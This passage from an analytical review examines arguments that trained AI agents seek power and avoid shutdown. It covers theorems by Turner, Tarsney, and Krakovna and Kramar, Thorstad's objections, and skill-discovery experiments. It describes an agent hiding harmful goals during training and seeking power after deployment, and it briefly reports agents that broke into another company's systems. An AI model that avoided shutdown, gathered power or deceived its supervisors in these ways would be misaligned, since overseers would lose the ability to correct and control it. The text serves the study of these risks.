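Tarsney's result gives more support to the inference that agents will pursue a position because it gives them more power. He describes an agent's position by the set of probability distributions over final outcomes that it could bring about. He makes few assumptions about the agent's goals: swapping the values of any two outcomes gives an equally likely set of values, no set of values is ruled out, and the agent isn't indifferent to everything. If one position offers everything another does and something more, such an agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the position improves on the other in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get there.

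Surviving usually gives an agent more power in this sense, because a living agent could do nothing and get roughly the result it would have got by dying. Reaching a doorway doesn't give it more power if goals concern only where the agent ends up, since it can get to the same cells from anywhere. Taking a key does if the agent can put it down again and has only one chance to take it.

But real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all of them and still predict what random agents are likely to do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each. Which position is better depends on how easy the agent is to please:

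| What the agent values | Expected value if it can rule one out | Expected value if it can favour one |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes at 1, one at 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome at 1, three at 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Predicting the choice requires knowing something about how the agent got its goals, and researchers know this for many trained agents. In most of the mazes and grid worlds described earlier, one place earned a reward and the rest earned nothing, which corresponds to the second row. The gap Tarsney identifies is therefore smaller for these agents than for an unknown superintelligence, although an agent may not learn the goal its designers rewarded.

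The difficulty also shrinks as an agent approaches absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Nearly every agent would want this unless the attempt required large sacrifices or the agent's prospects were already excellent. No agent in the skill-discovery experiments had the option of gaining such power. In Harris and simonsdsuo's maze, one agent could trap another in a dead end, but they only calculated the advantage of doing this and didn't train an agent to do it.

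Tarsney also leaves open how often one agent's power reduces another's. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept whatever another suggested, each has absolute power over the toppings. Agents that want different things and won't defer to each other are more likely to compete for power, and this is the case that matters for scale.

### Arguments that count goals

Turner and colleagues proved their 2021 theorems for optimal policies, which trained agents are not guaranteed to learn. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the argument to other ways of making decisions. It starts with a version of Pac-Man with three outcomes: dying to a ghost, eating a cherry and eating an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. Dying is the best outcome in two of them, and eating one of the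 fruits is best in the other four.

This kind of argument doesn't need the agent to be optimal. It is enough that the agent is retargetable, meaning that whenever it picks death, some change to its settings would make it pick a fruit instead. If every setting that leads to death has n distinct changes of this kind, settings that lead to survival outnumber those that lead to death by at least n to one. An agent that picks death whatever its settings isn't retargetable.

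Turner and Tadepalli also apply the argument to the first move in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has five actions. If every ordering of the rewards is equally likely, an agent that takes the action with the highest reward is four times as likely to do something else as to press down, but this isn't power-seeking in any ordinary sense. Counting outcomes supports the claim about power-seeking only if the larger set of outcomes requires the agent to stay alive or keep its options open.

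"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" treats training as another decision procedure, one that takes a designer's reward function and returns a policy. It predicts that more capable training methods will be easier to retarget and so will produce stronger tendencies. The novelty-seeking agents in Montezuma's Revenge are consistent with this. Those agents so rarely saved two keys for the last room that moving a reward there would probably have changed little. Changing the reward can't retarget an agent to a strategy it can't find, so the argument predicts little power-seeking from weak agents.

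Thorstad makes two objections to counting goals. He targets the 2021 paper but expects many of his points to apply to later theorems. First, he replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave. Each state is a harmless activity, such as counting sheep. If we replace the pit in the five-cell world with 20 connected cells, a far-sighted agent will enter and stay there under 20 in 25 uniformly random reward functions. With the original pit, it did so under one in six.

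Defenders can say that an intelligent agent would see that the 20 cells are much alike and treat them as one. Thorstad sympathises with this reply but thinks it gives up the counting argument, because the result now depends on which differences the agent cares about. His objection succeeds against any attempt to count goals without knowing which differences those are. Empowerment has the same weakness, as in the example of the dial with 1,024 useless settings.

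Second, Thorstad argues that counting rearranged goals reveals little about an agent's actual goals. He values helping an old lady across the street and would hate to rob her. Since he could also commit blackmail or murder, most rearrangements of his values would favour a crime, but his honesty isn't due to luck. A defender of instrumental convergence can point out that training did produce unintended goals in the maze agent and in the agent that ran right instead of fetching a coin. But those goals weren't random rearrangements, because training had rewarded them too.

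### Goals that survive training

Turner has warned against interpreting a reward function as a goal. Turner and Tadepalli explain in a footnote that reward adjusts a network during training, which affects how it behaves elsewhere, but doesn't ensure that the network will try to maximise reward in new situations. Turner has since called the results on optimal policies correct in their narrow claims but practically irrelevant to alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

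Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to connect the theorems to what an agent learned. They consider only goals under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. For the agent that learned to run right, these goals include reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. They then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on.

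Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent can move directly to any of four new states and stay there. One possible goal gives a reward of 50 for shutting down and 1, 2, 3 or 4 per step in the other states. Shutting down earns 50 once, while the best alternative earns a discounted total of 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40, so the agent shuts down. If we swap the 50 with the reward of any other state, staying in that state earns 500 and the agent avoids shutdown. These swaps don't affect the rewards in training, so the new goals fit the agent's training equally well. For every goal that favours shutdown, at least four favour avoiding it. In general, with n states that are worth returning to, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favour avoiding shutdown.

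This result depends on strong assumptions, most of which Krakovna and Kramar list. The agent must have learned a goal, and every goal that fits its training must be equally likely. The new situation must not lead to any state the agent saw in training. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that rewards are never negative. If they were all negative, a sufficiently far-sighted agent would always shut down, because it would receive a penalty once instead of forever. The constant in the DIAYN reward similarly affected whether simulated robots had a reason to survive.

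Krakovna and Kramar's result answers Thorstad better than the original theorems do, because it holds fixed what training has already determined. But in experiments, agents tended to learn goals that they met often or could see easily, which suggests that the goals training hasn't ruled out aren't equally likely. The result therefore shows how an agent could come to avoid shutdown without being trained to, but the fraction n/(n + 1) isn't a realistic estimate of how many agents would.

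### From some power to too much

An agent that seeks power may not seek enough of it to threaten people. Thorstad points out that many people want a monthly salary, fewer would rob a bank, and almost nobody tries to rule the world. An argument for catastrophe requires that many agents would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity. He adds that the theorems mostly concern an agent's reasons to avoid shutdown. Avoiding shutdown would help the agent keep power, but having reasons to avoid it doesn't show that the agent wants to take control. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to states, which can seek power without destroying every rival because they may also care a little about people elsewhere.

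One argument for scale has two premises: that people will deploy misaligned agents, and that misaligned agents will seek enough power to disempower humanity. Thorstad accepts that some misalignment is likely but argues that it can be harmless, as in an agent that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea. He thinks cases like the key-collecting agent depend on very simple systems. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would collect keys and ignore the chests, it rejected the idea and explained why.

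A model's answer to such a question is weak evidence of what it will do during a task. The agents that broke into another company's systems in July 2026 could presumably have explained why that was wrong. Thorstad's argument is easier to defend in a narrower form. These cases show that capable models can adopt means nobody asked for, but none of them shows an agent trying to gain control over humanity.

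*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes how small-scale evidence could be misleading. An agent with harmful goals might behave well in training because it expects supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. Rewarding this good behaviour would reinforce the harmful goals that motivated it, and the agent could seek power more openly after deployment. Skill-discovery experiments can't test this account, because a simulated ant or an Atari-playing agent has no supervisors whose reactions it could predict.

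### Do different methods agree on the useful states?

Several methods picked out the same states, such as doorways and the moment when a taxi picks up its passenger. A supporter of instrumental convergence can infer that these states are useful because of the environment itself, so capable agents will find them whatever their goals.

The main objection is that the methods aren't very independent. Researchers designed most of them to find well-connected states or changes in what the agent could reach, and tested many of them in the same few environments. Eigenoptions, which define subgoals differently, often led to far corners instead. The agreement among methods could therefore reflect what researchers were looking for as much as what agents need.

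This objection defeats the inference that agents will pursue these subgoals, since few of these methods had an agent choose a subgoal for its own task. The inference that the subgoals give an agent power also fails, because a doorway mostly saves time and picking up the passenger lowers POWER. But the objection doesn't defeat the claim that the subgoals are useful for many goals, which Şimşek and Barto's test with randomly chosen goals supports directly. The agreement between methods adds little to that support.

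### Survival that nobody rewarded

The curiosity-driven agents that learned to stay alive in Breakout are the best evidence in the skill-discovery literature that agents pursue instrumental goals, because survival was useful to them and nobody had rewarded them for it.

Critics can reply that agents had an incentive to stay alive because dying returned them to a familiar part of the game. They can also point out that seeking novelty led agents in Montezuma's Revenge to play beside a deadly skull.

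This objection limits the inference but doesn't defeat it. Under the thesis, survival is a means to other goals, so agents should protect themselves when dying would hinder those goals and stop when it wouldn't. The Crafter expert that ended its episodes early fits this prediction as well as the Breakout agents do. But this means nobody can predict whether an agent will protect itself without knowing its goals and what happens when it dies, which is close to Tarsney's point about power.

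Extending the result to permanent shutdown is harder, because an agent can't learn about it by trial and error. It would have to work out in advance that shutdown would be bad for its goals. Language models can reason this way, but they may also be imitating their training text.

### Subgoals that are only the next step

Many of the subgoals researchers found in trained agents, such as an intersection or the wall in the robot maze, were only steps in the given task. A critic of instrumental convergence can infer that reward teaches agents to seek the next step of a task rather than power in general.

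The evidence for this comes mostly from tasks with short horizons and environments with few resources to acquire. With a discount rate of 0.99, a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of an immediate one, so an agent has little reason to prepare for it. A local step can also gain a resource, like the extra wood that Director's manager set as a goal in Crafter.

The objection holds against most of this evidence, since an agent can't show a preference for resources in a maze that has none. It doesn't explain the wasted keys in Montezuma's Revenge, which remain evidence against the pursuit claim for agents of that kind.

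### Agents without lasting subgoals

In option collapse, options shrink to a single step or one option takes over. A critic could conclude from this that reward gives agents no reason to form lasting intermediate goals, including convergent ones.

Option collapse is almost no evidence against instrumental convergence, because an agent can pursue subgoals without having separate options for them. A single policy can still fetch a key and carry it to a door, and the networks trained on expert behaviour had internal subgoals without any options.

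Defenders can also explain many failures to seek resources by saying that the agents were too weak. This is often plausible, but if they say it about every failure, no experiment could count against the pursuit claim. Researchers could check whether an agent was too weak by starting some episodes with the key already in its hand. If it carries the key to the vault, it has learned what the key does. Other episodes could reward the agent for picking up the key, to test whether it can reach the key.

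The researchers would then offer the agent the key before it knew its goal, with no reward for taking it. Suppose half the goals are in the vault, fetching the key takes ten extra steps, and the key disappears if the agent leaves it behind. If the goals are otherwise equally far away and γ is 0.99, fetching the key raises the agent's expected reward by about 80%. If an agent passed both checks, trained on many such episodes and still regularly left the key behind, that would be evidence against the pursuit claim.
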